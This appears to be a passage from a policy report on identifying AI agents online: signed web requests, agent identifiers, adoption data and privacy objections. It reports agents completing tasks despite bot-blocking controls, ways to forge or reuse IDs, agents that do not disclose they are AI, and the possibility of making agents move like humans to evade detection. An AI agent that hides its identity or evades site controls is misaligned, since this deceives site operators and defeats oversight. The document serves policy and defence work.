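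Links between instances matter when one agent starts others. In Chan and colleagues' hypothetical example, an agent making scam phone calls starts many sub-agents, some with different providers. If the telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, investigators can follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the organisation that deployed it. It gives purchases as an example of an action that may merit one. For the Lisbon agent, a useful identifier would state:

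- that the visitor is an AI agent, and which system it runs on
- who deployed it, with a contact who can stop it at night
- which session the request belongs to
- what the agent may do, and until when

A travel site doesn't need a traveller's name until their AI agent makes a booking. Chan and colleagues likewise suggest showing different attributes to different parties, so that perhaps only the authorities could see who the user is.

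The identifier also has to be recognisable outside the company. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are unique within one domain, from global ones, which work across the internet. "Agent 14" is enough for the company's own logs, but the booking site needs a global identifier that it can trace to the company. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, describes a machine-readable card for this. The card gives the agent's identity, purpose, expected number of requests and cryptographic keys.

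An ID is of little use if anyone can copy it. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks: changing an ID in transit, forging one in someone else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections already protect against changes in transit. Digital signatures can protect against forgery and can also tie an ID to a particular message.

### How signed web requests work

Most programs that visit websites send a short text label with their name, but any program can send any label. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is developing a signed alternative. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain how it works:

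1. The agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address it controls.
2. The agent's software signs selected parts of a request with the matching private key. It adds the web address, the time and an expiry time.
3. The site fetches the public keys from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
4. The site applies its own rules to the address, for example by limiting requests or blocking them.

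A valid signature proves that somebody holding a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised. The booking site could therefore recognise the Lisbon agent from one visit to the next, but would still need a token or an account rule to determine that the agent isn't allowed to book in Zurich. An operator with a bad record can also abandon its address and set up another.

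The signature also does not prove that an AI model is involved, since a simple script can use the same key. Xu and Li propose testing for this with reading puzzles that are easy for language models but hard for simple scripts. Eight models answered with an overall accuracy of 96.5 per cent, using an average of 1,647 tokens (here, the small pieces of text that a model processes). The puzzles could make mass spam more expensive, but a script could call a model to solve one and then continue without it.

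The protection a signature gives depends on which parts of the request it covers. A minimal signature covers the site's name but not the page or the contents, so anyone who obtained it could reuse it for other requests to the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. For a booking, the signature should also cover the page and a digest of the contents, so that it isn't equally valid for a different hotel.

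The draft has no way to revoke a key immediately. The provider can remove a stolen key from its list, but a site keeps accepting the key until it refreshes its saved copy of the list. Suppose a site saves the list for 24 hours at 08:55 and a thief steals a key at 09:00. The site will accept requests the thief signs with it until 08:55 the next morning, even if the provider removes the key at once.

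### Adoption so far

Web Bot Auth is still being written. It became a working-group draft on 1 September 2026, according to the history page for IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Providers can already sign requests, but ChatGPT Agent was the only one of 30 agents that did so in data Staufer and colleagues collected up to 31 December 2025. Seven of the agents published stable labels and network addresses that sites could check, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

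In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested seven browsing agents on a website built for the study, with tasks that included booking a flight. They list four of the agents (Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern) as not using Web Bot Auth, a way for bots to identify themselves to websites. The researchers turned on free controls for blocking AI bots, provided by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, but six agents still completed the tasks. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which was in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. Wang and colleagues think this was probably because Manus had identified itself.

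If a site blocks the AI agents it recognises and lets the others through, providers have a reason not to identify their agents. Site operators who want agents identified need to offer something in return, such as higher request limits or fewer CAPTCHAs.

Sites can also try to recognise agents by their behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained a program on how seven agents and 56 students typed, scrolled and used the mouse, together with details of their browsers. It detected all seven agents. One strong clue was that the agents' pointers jumped straight to where they clicked, while people's moved across the screen. But a version that used only behaviour did much worse on tasks it hadn't been trained on, and developers could make their agents move more like people. Detection is therefore useful as a fallback but probably won't keep working.

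*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a file called agents.txt, in which a site would set rules for each type of agent. The paper's example file allows a personal agent 100,000 tokens a day, requires a licence from programs that collect training data, and refuses malicious bots. The site would enforce these rules using the identification data that agents send with each request. A signature could confirm who sent that data but not whether it is true, and the operator of a malicious bot has an incentive to identify the bot as a personal agent.

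NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In a concept paper open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026, Booth and colleagues mostly ask how to identify agents, link them to the people they act for, keep reliable logs and withdraw the agents' keys. They plan a project to show how existing standards can answer these questions, leading to a practice guide with example systems. Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a talk scheduled for 10 November.

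The first phase of NIST's project covers agents inside organisations and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. It could help the Lisbon company issue and revoke its agent's credentials, but it wouldn't help the booking site with the harder problem of deciding what to do with an agent it has never encountered.

### Objections to identifying agents

The main objection is privacy. An identifier that stays the same across sites works like a tracking cookie, and companies that compare their records could link a person's flights, hotels and pharmacy orders. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that governments could force providers to reveal the users behind particular IDs, and that businesses could try to influence particular customers' agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

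Meunier and Major advise providers to use keys that represent a company or role instead of a person. If 100,000 customers share one key, a site can't single out any of them by the signature, but it also can't block one troublesome customer without blocking the rest. A better compromise is for the provider to add a random identifier to each session and keep the link to the customer private, much as a drone can broadcast a session ID under Remote ID. The records of those links then become a target for thieves, so the provider should delete them after a fixed period.

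If an agent logs in with an employee's account, the site records everything the agent does under the employee's name. When somebody disputes a €480 booking, neither the site nor the company can easily tell whether the employee or the agent made it. Giving each agent its own account or token solves this where the service allows it. Elsewhere, the agent's software can sign the agent's requests to distinguish them from the employee's, but this works only if it signs every request. People can also lend an ID to somebody else, though Chan and colleagues think the risk to the ID's reputation may discourage them.

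The strongest practical objection is that identification doesn't cover agents whose operators refuse to use it. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for a user. That argument is fair for reading a single page at a user's request, but weaker for purchases or heavy use, because one person can run hundreds of agents at once, which is rarely possible with human assistants.

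Refusing all unidentified agents would also cause problems, because people who run agents on their own computers may have no provider to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service for them, modelled on the one that issues security certificates to websites. They recommend limited experiments in which services slow down agents without IDs but still let them in. Stricter requirements would apply to large payments and to contacting people. A site can't infer much from a missing signature, since most web requests don't have one. But it can require a signature on every booking from an account that a company has registered for its agent, so the Lisbon company's disclosure limit can work even though a general rule would be hard to enforce.

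### Which location counts

A drone is in one place at a time, but a booking by an agent involves several. Suppose the Lisbon company's employee is in Tokyo, the agent's browser runs on a server in Virginia, its model runs on a server in Ireland, the booking site's server is in Frankfurt, and the hotel is in Porto. The model, the site and the hotel are in the European Union, but the employee and the browser are not. If the company's limit is "only in the European Union", it has to specify which location the limit applies to.

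| Rule | Location that matters | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Business trips only within the EU | The hotel, or the airports | The booking service |
| A fare for residents of Portugal | The traveller's home | The airline, from an identity document |
| Personal data must stay in the EU | Every server that handles the data | The company, through contracts and audits |
| A site open only to people in one country | The user | The site, but not reliably |

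Some lessons from devices also apply to AI agents. Like a drone's height limit, a regional limit on an agent can be stricter or laxer than intended if it uses the wrong location. The check also needs current data, and somebody other than the agent's operator should run it.

The link between the user's position and the device's doesn't carry over from Starlink to websites. A Starlink terminal has to be where its user needs the connection, but a website normally has only the visitor's network address, which indicates where the traffic entered the internet. Wang and colleagues note that some browsing agents run on the user's own computer and others in the cloud. The employee in Tokyo could therefore appear to be in Tokyo with one agent and in Virginia with another.

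A signature on the request doesn't solve this, because the signature doesn't depend on the network address. Timing the reply, as with AI chips, would help locate the machine that holds the key, but not its user.

A regional limit on bookings is easier to enforce than a geofence on a vehicle, because a hotel has no braking distance to allow for and the service can check its address before accepting the booking. Somebody still has to decide whether to allow cases such as a flight from Lisbon to Athens with a change in Zurich. The company should be wary of checking the seller's country instead of the hotel's, since a site based in Amsterdam can sell a room in Bali. It should try to book such a room before it trusts the limit.
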